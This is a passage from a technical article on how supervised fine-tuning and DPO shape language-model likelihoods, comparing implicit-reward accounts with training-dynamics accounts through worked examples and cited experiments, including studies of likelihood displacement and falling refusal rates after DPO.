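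| Mistral 7B, after DPO | 15.6 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.6 |

The lower rate helped a little after SFT and more after DPO. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe the rise from 15.6% to 21.5% as part of a relative gain of "up to 25%", but it is a gain of 38%. In discussing the results, they give the 25% figure for Mistral with SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. That figure is consistent with the baseline of 24.1% and the gain of about six points they report there. For Llama with SimPO, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 28.5%.

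Not every score improved. On Arena-Hard, Mistral with SimPO fell from 22.6 to 14.9. The lower-rate and usual-rate models may also differ in more than the learning rate, because Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate models themselves but used checkpoints released by SimPO's developers for the usual rate.

The other two divergences did slightly worse than lower-rate SFT before DPO but better after it, by 0.2 to 0.7 points on Llama and 1.6 to 2.1 on Mistral. The Llama differences are too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues did not get usable results from the KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences, whose losses reached 6 × 10⁷ even after clipping.

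These results favour staying closer to the base model during SFT, but they are weak evidence for the derivation. A lower learning rate leaves the optimum of the loss unchanged and moves the model less far towards it in a given number of steps, so it does not restore the missing term. It could also be recommended as a guard against overfitting, without any reference to implicit rewards.

### One reward or two

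The single-reward account and the two-term account use the same algebra. If the expert is optimal for a reward r with a KL penalty towards the base model π0, the expert's answers have the distribution π0 exp(r/β)/Z. Wu and colleagues give the same formula for the SFT model, with V instead of r/β. The two accounts differ in how they relate r to the reward that people's comparisons reveal.

If SFT and preference optimisation recovered exactly the same reward, with the same β, DPO would add r/β a second time, because it starts from the SFT model and measures gains relative to it. The likelihood shift would be 2r/β − C, and the two stages would rank all answers to a prompt identically. But in the earlier example, SFT gives both kinds of answer the same score, and only preference optimisation separates them. Wang and colleagues need not claim that the rewards are identical, since the data differ.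 But if the two rewards can differ freely, "one kind of reward" means little more than that each is a log-ratio.

Their evidence on this is mixed. During SFT they computed the DPO loss on annotated answer pairs from AlpacaEval 2, without training on it, and found that models with a lower loss tended to score better on that benchmark. This suggests that imitation teaches something about preferences. They also ran DPO from checkpoints taken early in SFT and found that downstream performance followed the model's estimate of its own expected reward, which rose quickly and had settled by about 150 steps.

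The result that fits this account least well comes from alternating between SFT and DPO. Wang and colleagues split the data for each into four parts and switched between them. The length-controlled win rate rose to 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three DPO rounds, but fell to 4.6%, 4.8% and 5.1% after the SFT rounds that followed them. It was 5.0% after the last DPO round. Trying to minimise both losses together also gave poor results. Wang and colleagues call the two objectives "inherently conflicting" in this setting, and suggest that training might go better on tasks whose demonstrations are closer to optimal. If SFT and DPO were estimating a similar reward, they shouldn't undo each other this much, unless the example answers were a poor guide to what the judge liked.

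Wang and colleagues argue that after SFT, a language model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, estimate the future reward of each token. In a further test, they trained four Llama models on separate quarters of UltraChat, had each model score the steps of solutions to mathematics problems, and compared the rankings. The four models agreed almost perfectly, and their agreement with two other chat models was positive but lower. However, all four had the same base model, so they might have agreed just as closely without learning any reward.

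Researchers also use "implicit reward" for a different quantity in SFT. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient as a reinforcement-learning gradient in which the model samples its own answers and earns a reward of 1/π(y | x) only when it reproduces the example exactly. The reward is 100 when the example has probability 0.01 and falls to 2 once that probability reaches 0.5. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this weighting as pathological because its variance is unbounded as the probability approaches zero. This reward changes during training and does not involve the base model, so it cannot replace the log-ratio in either account.

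### When maximum likelihood solves the constrained problem

SFT maximises likelihood, which by a classical result also solves Wu and colleagues' constrained problem if the model is restricted to exponential tilts of the base model by the quality score.

Let v be the quality score before any rescaling, and consider only models of the form

p(y) = π0(y) exp(λ v(y)) / Z(λ)

with λ as the single adjustable number. The average log-likelihood of the data under such a model is

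average of log π0 + λ × (average of v in the data) − log Z(λ)

The constrained problem can also be solved by choosing the λ that maximises λμ − log Z(λ), where μ is the required quality. This is the dual problem, which comes from substituting the tilted distribution into the Lagrangian. If μ is the average quality of the data, this objective differs from the data's average log-likelihood under the tilted model only by the average of log π0, which does not depend on λ. The same λ therefore maximises both, and at that λ the model's average quality equals that of the data.

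In the example, v is 0 for the question and 1 for either answer. The data contain the question, the plain answer and the well-organised answer in proportions of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, so their average quality is 0.90. The best λ is again ln 21, and the fitted model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. It matches the data's average quality but keeps the base model's odds of two to one between the plain and the well-organised answer, although the odds in the data are one to two.

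A large neural network is not confined to this family. It can learn that the well-organised answer is more common in the data, which raises the average log-likelihood from −1.11 to −0.90. Because the average SFT loss is KL(data ‖ model) plus a constant, an unrestricted model trained to convergence matches the data distribution. The duality still holds, but only trivially. With a separate score for every possible response, the tilts include all distributions, and the constraint requires the model to match every probability.

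*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) makes the same point for single tokens. It writes the training target as a mixture of the observed token and a distribution over alternatives. The designer chooses how much weight to put on the observed token and how to distribute the rest. Ordinary SFT puts all the weight on the observed token, leaving none for alternatives that were plausible under the base model.

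If π1 equals the data distribution, the instruction term has to be

V(y) = log [data(y) / π0(y)]

up to a constant. In the example this is −1.95, 0.41 and 1.79. Setting the question to zero gives 0, 2.35 and 3.74, where the true quality scores, multiplied by λ, were 0, 3.04 and 3.04. V has absorbed everything that distinguishes the data from the base model's own writing, including how common each kind of answer happens to be.

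The usual case is worse, because most prompts in an SFT dataset come with only one answer. A model that copies the dataset perfectly puts all the probability on that answer. V is then minus infinity for every other answer, good or bad, so it depends only on whether an answer was in the dataset.

Developers stop training long before that, and what the model learns from one prompt carries over to others. V therefore stays finite and may well track quality. But this depends on how networks generalise, which the constrained problem doesn't describe. Wu and colleagues argue that a real SFT model concentrates its probability where the ideal one does, but their argument assumes that the data come from something like the tilt.

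### Curated data as a filter

A good reply to this objection is that if a curator filtered the data from the base model's own responses, the data already follow the tilt. A model that copied them perfectly would be exactly the SFT model that the two-term account predicts, and V would be the curator's standard.

The reply works when developers sample answers from the model they are about to train and keep the good ones. When a different writer w supplied the candidates, the same filter gives

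log [data(y) / π0(y)] = V(y) + log [w(y) / π0(y)] − constant

Suppose the data in the example came from a writer who produces the question 70% of the time, the plain answer 10% and the well-organised answer 20%, and a curator who keeps every answer but only one question in 21. The curated data is then 10% question, 30% plain answer and 60% well-organised answer. The curator treated both kinds of answer alike, so the whole difference between their log-ratios, ln 4 or 1.39, reflects the writer's habits. Human demonstrators and stronger chat models are both writers of this sort. Copying their style may be part of what developers want, but the difference in log-ratios still doesn't measure how well an answer follows instructions.

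A related argument connects filtered data to reward without assuming that training reaches its optimum. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Qin and Springenberg, who treat SFT on curated data as maximising a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective. Suppose that an acceptable answer earns 1 and any other answer 0, and that the data are the acceptable answers among those the base model wrote. Because any positive number z is at least 1 + log z, a model's average reward is at least

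a × (1 + average over the data of [log π(y | x) − log π0(y | x)])

where a is the base model's own rate of acceptable answers. SFT raises this bound. At the start of training the bound is exact, and it loosens as the model moves away. If a is 0.30, a model that copies the accepted answers perfectly earns an average reward of 1, but the bound guarantees only 0.66. So SFT on filtered data does raise a guaranteed minimum of reward. The reward in question is whatever the filter checked, and the argument again needs candidates from the reference model.

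### Adding the pull explicitly

If ordinary SFT lacks the KL term, the obvious remedy is to put it in. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) writes the result as a constrained problem: minimise the SFT loss on an example while keeping the divergence from a reference model below a budget, with a smaller budget for riskier examples. The reference there is an aligned model that further fine-tuning might make unsafe. With the base model as the reference and a fixed penalty λ, the objective would be

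minimise −(average of log π(y | x) over the data) + λ × KL(π ‖ π0)

In the example, with λ at 1, the best model has probabilities of about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31, which lie between those of the base model and the data. Responses that never occur in the data keep the same odds relative to one another as under the base model. The instruction term is then finite, but it gives all those responses the same score, so the network still has to generalise to tell good ones from bad.

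Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared such a penalty with a method borrowed from reinforcement learning. Their method stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its probability is more than 28% higher than it was under a recent copy of the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on long solutions to mathematics problems. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

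| Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25 | 73.94 |
| SFT | 22.08 | 54.42 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 19.27 | 55.44 |
| Clipped, against the fixed initial model | 13.02 | 76.46 |
| Clipped, against a copy updated every 4 steps | 22.50 | 72.08 |

The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.5, reduced mathematical ability somewhat and prevented almost none of the loss in instruction-following. A different coefficient might have done better, but this result counts against the idea that the missing term causes SFT's problems. Clipping against the fixed initial model, which is closer to the two-term account, preserved instruction-following but taught the model little mathematics. The version that achieved both updates its reference as the model changes. It limits how fast the model changes but not how far, much as a lower learning rate does.

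The entropy of the models' predictions also gives some indication of how closely SFT copies its data. Over about ten passes through the data, entropy under ordinary SFT dropped sharply after each pass, with or without the KL penalty, while clipping gave a smoother curve. Zhu, Xie and colleagues interpret the sharp drops as a sign of overfitting.

A second group of methods keeps the form of the SFT loss but gives each token its own weight. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) weights each token by its current probability, which cancels the factor 1/π in the implicit reward that Jiang and colleagues describe. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that DFT makes the model drift steadily from its reference distribution. It adds a KL term to keep the model close to where it started.

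*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights from the frozen pretrained model instead. This brings SFT closer to a true exponential tilt. If the data contain several continuations of the same context, the weighted loss is lowest when π is proportional to data × π0, so the base model acts as a prior and the score is log data. The ordinary SFT loss is lowest at π = data, which does not depend on the base model. If the data contain only one continuation, both losses are lowest when it gets all the probability, and the weights change only how much each token counts in training.

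In a test on medical questions, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT and 35.8% with weights from the pretrained model. The benefit fell substantially when they fine-tuned the reference before freezing it, even on as few as 2,000 examples, a small fraction of what developers normally use. A frozen reference is therefore not enough by itself, and the untouched base model holds information that training erases.

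Wang, Salzmann and colleagues argue that the weights measure how well the pretrained model already supports a token, and that learning well-supported tokens does less damage to existing knowledge. One of their own comparisons complicates this argument. Training only on the half of the tokens to which the pretrained model gave the highest probability scored 30.6%, below the model before fine-tuning, while training only on the least probable half scored 35.7%, nearly as good as the full weighting. For medical knowledge, at least, much of the useful signal in SFT came from tokens to which the pretrained model gave low probability. They acknowledge that weighting by probability can favour easy tokens and suppress what a model needs to learn in an unfamiliar field, and they offer a second version that selects tokens by rank and cumulative probability.

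## The training-dynamics account: likelihoods follow gradient steps

Both accounts so far explain a fine-tuned model as the optimal solution to a training problem. Training stops short of the optimum, so the training-dynamics account looks at individual gradient updates. An update on one answer also changes the likelihoods of others because they all depend on the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applies this approach to SFT and DPO, and Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the derivation.

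### One gradient step

Let θ be the model's weights, η the learning rate and u the answer that the model trains on in the current step. Gradient descent changes θ by −η times the gradient of the loss on u. Now take another answer o, possibly to a different prompt. For a small change in the weights, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

change in log π(o) ≈ −η × ∇log π(o) · ∇loss(u)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In SFT the loss on u is −log π(u), so

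change in log π(o) ≈ η × ∇log π(o) · ∇log π(u)

Training on u raises the likelihood of o if the weight changes that favour u also favour o, and lowers it if they conflict. The error is of order η², which is negligible for one small step, though Ren acknowledges that it can matter over a long run.

Using the chain rule, Ren splits the formula at the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities. When u and o are single tokens in two contexts, the changes in log-probability for the whole vocabulary in o's context are

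−η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, which is one for the trained token and zero for the rest. It sets the direction and strength of the update, and it shrinks as the model learns the example. K is the product of the logits' gradients in the two contexts, and measures how strongly an update in one affects the other. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Ren found that training on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, but had almost no effect for a 0. A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit change, which keeps the probabilities summing to one.

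We can apply this to the earlier example by treating each of the three responses as a single token. The base model assigns probability 0.70 to another question, 0.20 to the plain answer and 0.10 to the well-organised answer. We assume that η is 0.1, that SFT takes one step on the well-organised answer, and that K passes each push on unchanged. G is (0.70, 0.20, −0.90), so the logits change by −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09. The probability-weighted average of these changes is −0.044, and subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of −0.026, +0.024 and +0.134. The plain answer becomes more likely even though its logit fell, because the question's logit fell more.

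On the more clearly phrased prompt, the base model's probabilities were 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. If K transmits half the push, the same step changes the log-probabilities on this prompt by −0.039, −0.014 and +0.041, so the plain answer becomes less likely. Neither calculation uses a quality score for the plain answer.

For longer answers, the formula adds up the effects of all tokens in u on each token in o. Adding up all the steps in both stages gives the likelihood shift, apart from approximation errors. To reason about many steps at once, Ren assumes that K changes slowly enough to preserve the ranking of how strongly examples influence one another.

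### Many steps of supervised fine-tuning

Ren tested these ideas by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from a preference dataset. For 500 of the training prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response during training.

The likelihood of the example answers rose throughout SFT, while that of their paraphrases rose at first and later fell. Early on, a paraphrase's similarity to the example raises its likelihood, but this effect fades as the model learns the example and G shrinks. Meanwhile, the example takes up more of the total probability, which lowers the likelihood of everything else. Randomly shuffled words, which have little similarity to the example, became less likely from the start.

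The likelihood of answers to other training prompts kept rising, even though those answers did not fit the prompt. It rises because the answers are similar to the example and because the model also trains on them directly. Ren suggests that this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model takes a phrase from one context and uses it in another where it does not belong.

### Pushing an answer down

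A DPO step raises the likelihood of the chosen answer, as an SFT step would, and lowers the likelihood of the rejected answer by applying an SFT step in reverse. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering an answer's likelihood can have a large side effect, which they call the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and takes one large gradient step (η = 1) to lower C. The logits change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. B loses about half its probability, although the step was meant to lower only C. In Ren's analysis, the most likely of the other answers always gains probability. The squeeze also tends to be worse when the distribution is already concentrated and when the answer being lowered is already unlikely. DPO makes rejected answers steadily less likely, so the effect grows during training.

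But if the same step also raises B with equal strength, most of these changes cancel. The logits then change by 0, +1 and −1, and B rises to 0.21. Ren concedes that this cancellation conflicts with what happens in practice. The proposed explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers share a context only until they first differ. After that, the two pushes act in increasingly different contexts and cancel less. In a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, training only on positive sequences flattened the predictions, while training on equally long positive and negative sequences concentrated them.

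The rejected answers to all the other prompts add small downward pushes. When Ren ran DPO after ten epochs of SFT, most responses lost probability much faster than in SFT at the same learning rate. Even shuffled words lost probability faster, although they resembled neither answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeeze to errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply, and recommends an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature.

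### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the preferred answers become less likely, can occur even with a single prompt and one-token answers, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers first ran one epoch of SFT with the preferred tokens as labels, then DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

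| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
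| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, much of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues explain this by how the model computes logits. The last layer holds a vector for every token, and a token's logit is the dot product of this vector with a hidden state that represents the prompt. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a simplified example, the vectors are single numbers: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" gives the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, which points towards "Yes". A step of 0.1 changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. If "No" starts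 with probability 0.90 and the others with 0.05 each, the log-probabilities change by about −0.105, −0.005 and +0.195. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but both become less likely while "Yes" becomes more likely.

Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the probability of No, so No becomes less likely only when the change in the hidden state outweighs this effect. The proof treats the hidden states as freely trainable. Under that assumption, the preferred token does worse the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's vector. It also does worse when the vectors of other probable tokens align with the difference between those two vectors.

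For longer answers, the hidden states after each token matter too. Razin and colleagues add them up to H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one, and define a similarity score, CHES, as

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

They ranked pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, ordering the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ordering them by displacement. Preferred answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits separating the two answers was not a useful predictor of displacement.

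Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and the labels favoured refusals over other answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, so displacement may usually be harmless there.

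### Incentives and gradient directions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, separate the part of an update that depends on the loss from the part that depends on the model and data. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. For any loss that depends on the model only through these two log-probabilities, the update direction is

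d⁺ × s⁺ − d⁻ × s⁻

The loss determines only the numbers d⁺ and d⁻, the incentives. In the limit of very small steps, the log-probabilities change at the rates

chosen: d⁺ ‖s⁺‖² − d⁻ (s⁺ · s⁻)

rejected: d⁺ (s⁺ · s⁻) − d⁻ ‖s⁻‖²

The product s⁺ · s⁻ also appears in the per-step formula, and it is usually positive in fine-tuning. Lowering the rejected answer's likelihood therefore usually pushes the chosen answer's likelihood down too. In DPO, d⁺ always equals d⁻, so the chosen answer's likelihood falls whenever s⁺ · s⁻ is greater than ‖s⁺‖².

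Suppose s⁺ has length 1, s⁻ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. With both incentives, d⁺ and d⁻, at 1, the chosen answer changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one at 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so the margin grows quickly while both answers fall. For the rejected answer to fall without the chosen one falling too, d⁺/d⁻ must lie between 1.2 and 3.33, a range Chen, Wu and colleagues call the disentanglement band. DPO's ratio of 1 is outside the band here, while a ratio of 1.5 would let the chosen answer rise.

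Some newer losses set each incentive by its own answer's log-ratio, so the upward and downward pushes can differ. Chen, Wu and colleagues also propose rescaling the two incentives during training to stay within the band. They report that this often improves benchmark results. They use the equations to explain which way the probabilities move and do not claim to predict exact training curves.

### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

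The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(z), where z is β times the chosen answer's gain minus the rejected answer's gain. It splits into two parts:

−log σ(z) = −z/2 + log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2))

The first part, the optimising one, keeps falling as the margin z grows. The second, the regularising one, is lowest at z = 0 and has the same value for z and −z, so it does not depend on which answer won. If labellers choose the well-organised answer over the plain one 56% of the time, the two parts balance at z = 0.24, the true difference in reward. But if each pair has only one label, as is common, no finite margin balances them. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the final margin depends on when training stops.

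Even a finite margin does not fix the probabilities, a problem called likelihood underdetermination. With β at 0.1, z = 0.24 requires the well-organised answer to become 5.5 times as likely as the plain one. The ideal aligned model has probabilities of 0.025, 0.15 and 0.825 for the question, the plain answer and the well-organised answer. A model with 0.90, 0.015 and 0.085 has the same ratio between the two answers. If labellers compared only those two, it also has the same loss, although the winning answer has fallen from 0.30 under the SFT model to 0.085. A regularising part that also covered pairs involving the question would remove the underdetermination, because the loss would then depend on every ratio and the probabilities must sum to one.

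In information theory, the surprisal of an answer is minus its log-probability, so DPO's log-ratio is the amount by which training has reduced the answer's surprisal. In the second model, surprisal rose by 1.27 for the well-organised answer and by 3.66 for the plain one, and the loss depends only on the difference, about 2.40. On the Bayesian reading, the ratios π/πref, rescaled to sum to one, are the evidence behind the update. The well-organised answer has 85% of this weight in the ideal model, but in the second model 97% is on the question, which no labeller compared with anything.

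Asadi et al. (2026) respond to this freedom in *C2-DPO* by constraining how much probability can move between the preferred and rejected answers, and they report better results than with plain DPO.

### DPO under ordinary learning constraints

DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum when the comparisons cover all the answers and the model is unconstrained. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the constraints unavoidable in real training can undermine this equivalence and therefore the usual justification for DPO. They rederive DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem in a way that remains valid under such constraints.

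In the example, both methods would reach the ideal aligned model without constraints, but a constraint on the network can make their results differ. Suppose the network represents the question and the well-organised answer so similarly that training can only raise or lower their probabilities together, keeping their SFT odds of one to three. The true values of R/β are still 0, 0 and 2.40, and labellers compare all three pairs equally often. Reinforcement learning fits the reward first and applies the constraint only to the language model. It averages the reward over the model's own answers, so the joint group has an average R/β of 0.75 × 2.40 = 1.80, and the best achievable probabilities are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. DPO fits the reward through the constrained model and averages over the labelled pairs, which count the question and the well-organised answer equally. The group therefore gets an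 R/β of about 1.20, and the probabilities are 0.17, 0.31 and 0.52.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a further assumption, that the optimal model itself favours the answers people prefer. They argue that otherwise DPO can reduce its loss by improving on the reference model while still favouring the worse answer. This can happen when β is large. With β at 1, a reward difference of 0.24 raises the odds of the well-organised answer over the plain one only from 0.50 to 0.64, so the model still writes the plain answer more often. DPO and reinforcement learning have the same exact optimum in this case, but it does not match people's preferences.

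### Whether the optimum still predicts the direction

A defender of the optimisation accounts can accept that training stops before reaching the optimum and still hold that the optimum predicts the direction of change. Korbak and colleagues showed that any gain in the KL-penalised objective brings the model closer to the ideal model. Displacement alone does not refute this view, because a tilt can also lower the probability of a good answer when a better one exists, as it did with the plain answer.

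The rise and fall of paraphrases in Ren's experiments fits a tilt whose strength λ grows during SFT. An answer's likelihood rises while its score is above the model's current average and falls once the average exceeds its score. But late in training, paraphrases were falling while answers to the wrong prompts were still rising. A single tilt could produce this only if it scored the wrong answers above the paraphrases, and no reasonable measure of instruction-following would do that. This counts against the usual interpretation of V as such a measure, but not against the existence of some score.

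A fair test of the preference stage needs a reward measured independently of the two models, because a reward defined as their log-ratio always fits. If the tuned model is at the optimum, average reward cannot fall, and of two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher reward must become more likely relative to the other. A clear and repeated reversal would count against the reply.

The refusal experiment comes close to such a reversal. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties between two refusals at random, so the labels amounted to one reward for refusing and a lower one for complying. Tilting a model by that reward has to raise its refusal rate, but one model's rate fell by more than half. The defender can answer that most pairs contained two refusals and so gave little information about compliance. That answer attributes the drop to DPO's fixed data, not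 to the optimum.

That answer doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which scores the answers the model writes during training. More decisive evidence would come from a reinforcement-learning run where average reward rises as it should, but the log-ratios of answers the model never sampled follow their gradient similarity to the sampled ones, even where an independent reward ranks them the other way. The optimum would then predict what the model writes, but not how the likelihood of other text, such as human writing, changes.

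## Can the two terms be told apart from the first and last models?

Suppose both training stages reach their optimum exactly, so the two-term formula holds for every text. The likelihood shift of each text then gives one equation with two unknowns, V and R/β. Scoring more texts does not help, because each new text adds two more unknowns.

Take any function f that assigns a number to each response, add it to V and subtract it from R/β:

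V′(y) = V(y) + f(y)

R′(y)/β = R(y)/β − f(y)

The sum stays the same for every response. The first tilt now produces a different SFT model, π1′, whose probabilities are proportional to π1(y) exp(f(y)). The second tilt removes the factor exp(f(y)) and ends at the same π2. The only condition on f is that the probabilities of π1′ can be rescaled to add up to one. Almost any model could therefore have come between the base model and the aligned model, and each would give its own pair of terms.

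### A rival intermediate model

The responses in the three-response example are another question, the plain answer and the well-organised answer. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the SFT model gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and the aligned model gives them 0.025, 0.15 and 0.825. A rival SFT model could instead give them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, with the same base and aligned models. These are the expert's proportions from the discussion of imitation, so an SFT model that copied the expert's data perfectly would give these probabilities too.

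| Response | Δ | V, original | R/β, original | V, rival | R/β, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | −3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain answer | −0.29 | 3.04 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.69 |
| Well-organised answer | 2.11 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 3.74 | 1.70 |

The constant C is 3.33 in both cases. The well-organised answer shifts by 2.40 more than the plain answer. With the original SFT model, the preference term accounts for all of that difference. With the rival, the instruction term accounts for 1.39 of it and the preference term for 1.01.

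The two versions also imply different preferences among labellers. With β at 0.1, labellers in the original version choose the well-organised answer over the plain one 56% of the time and have no preference between the plain answer and another question. In the rival version, they choose the well-organised answer over the plain one about 53% of the time and slightly prefer the plain answer to another question.

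The original and the rival also differ in how much each stage contributes. The average shift over the aligned model's own answers is 1.61. Preference optimisation accounts for 0.59 of this (37%) in the original, but only 0.12 (8%) with the rival.

The first and last models don't even determine which answer labellers prefer. They are also consistent with an SFT model with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. In that case, the second stage would have moved probability back towards the plain answer, so labellers would have to prefer it to the well-organised one.

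So studies that use only two models can interpret the same number differently. Liu and colleagues treat it as a single implicit reward, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a sum of two terms, but their detectors need only the total.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) treats SFT and reinforcement learning as one process, "alignment tuning", and does not separate their effects. An aligned model answers a query, always choosing the most probable token, and the paper then checks how the base model ranks each of those tokens in the same context. A token outside the base model's top three counts as shifted. This method locates the changes within an answer, but either stage could have caused them.

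### β and the constants that depend on the prompt

With the SFT model, we can compute log π2 − log π1, but this gives the reward only in units of β. If β is 0.1, a log-ratio difference of 2.40 means a reward difference of 0.24, and labellers choose the better answer 56% of the time. If β is 0.5, the same log-ratio difference means a reward difference of 1.20, and they choose the better answer 77% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used both values, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. V has a similar problem, because its scale includes the multiplier λ.

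The arbitrary number that can be added to the reward of every answer to a prompt also remains unknown. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a number.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that, for a fixed reference model and a fixed β, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that can be written as β times the log-ratio of a model's probabilities to the reference model's. If there were two, they would differ by some g(x) that depends only on the prompt, and one model's probability for every answer would be the other's multiplied by exp(g(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the multiplier must be one and g(x) must be zero. If the preference stage reached its optimum, then π1, π2 and β together determine everything about R that comparisons between answers could reveal.

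The function f, by contrast, varies between answers to the same prompt, so the original and rival rewards are not equivalent, and a large enough set of comparisons would distinguish them. The uniqueness proof doesn't rule out either reward, because it assumes the reference model is known, and someone with only π0 and π2 doesn't know it.

### Every pair of models has an implicit reward

The theorem behind DPO requires little more than that the reference model give every answer a positive probability. Language models do this because they compute token probabilities with an exponential function. If two models give positive probability to the same answers, each is the optimum of some KL-penalised problem that uses the other as its reference.

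The easiest way to see this is to swap the models, so that the aligned model is the starting point and the base model is the result of training. The implicit reward, in units of β, is then −(V + R/β) plus a constant. In the example, this reward is 5.44 higher for answering a question with another question than for giving a well-organised answer. No developer trained a model on this reward, but it follows from the same algebra as the reward in the two-term account.

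The existence of an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that anything like it guided training.

### What would identify the terms

The most direct remedy is to save the SFT model. One can then compute log π1 − log π0 and log π2 − log π1 for any text, without assuming that either stage reached its optimum. The saved checkpoint has to be the one from which preference optimisation started and towards which the KL penalty pulled.

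Even with the right checkpoint, the split separates stages of training, not kinds of quality. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they fine-tuned a copy of Pythia-2.8B on the answers people had chosen. In that case, log π1 − log π0 already reflects people's preferences, so calling it an instruction term would be misleading.

One could also restrict what V may depend on. If V depends only on format, two answers with the same format have the same V, and any difference in their shifts must come from R/β. In the example, one could assume that V is the same for every response that answers the question. The whole 2.40 would then belong to the preference term, and the rival would be excluded. But this conclusion depends on the assumption, which would be false if SFT had copied the expert's data.

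Stronger restrictions can be tested with π0 and π2 alone. Suppose V depends only on format and R only on content. Write four answers to one prompt, combining good or bad format with content that labellers like or dislike:

| | Liked content | Disliked content |
|---|---|---|
| Good format | Δ = 5 | Δ = 3 |
| Bad format | Δ = 2 | Δ = 0 |

These invented shifts pass the test, because good format adds 3 with either content and liked content adds 2 with either format. If the first shift were 7, no such V and R could exist. Passing the test would not show that the 3 came from SFT, because labellers may also reward good format. Wu and colleagues' names for V and R suggest such restrictions, but their derivation does not impose them.

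With the preference data and β, one can also estimate R from the comparisons, divide it by β to get the preference term, and subtract that from the shift to get V. This assumes that preference optimisation reached its optimum. It also requires a lot of data, because dividing by a small β magnifies errors. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.05 in a reward becomes an error of 0.5 in the preference term. In the example, labellers would choose the well-organised answer 56% of the time under one candidate SFT model and 53% under the other. Separating those percentages by two standard errors takes over 800 comparisons of the two answers.

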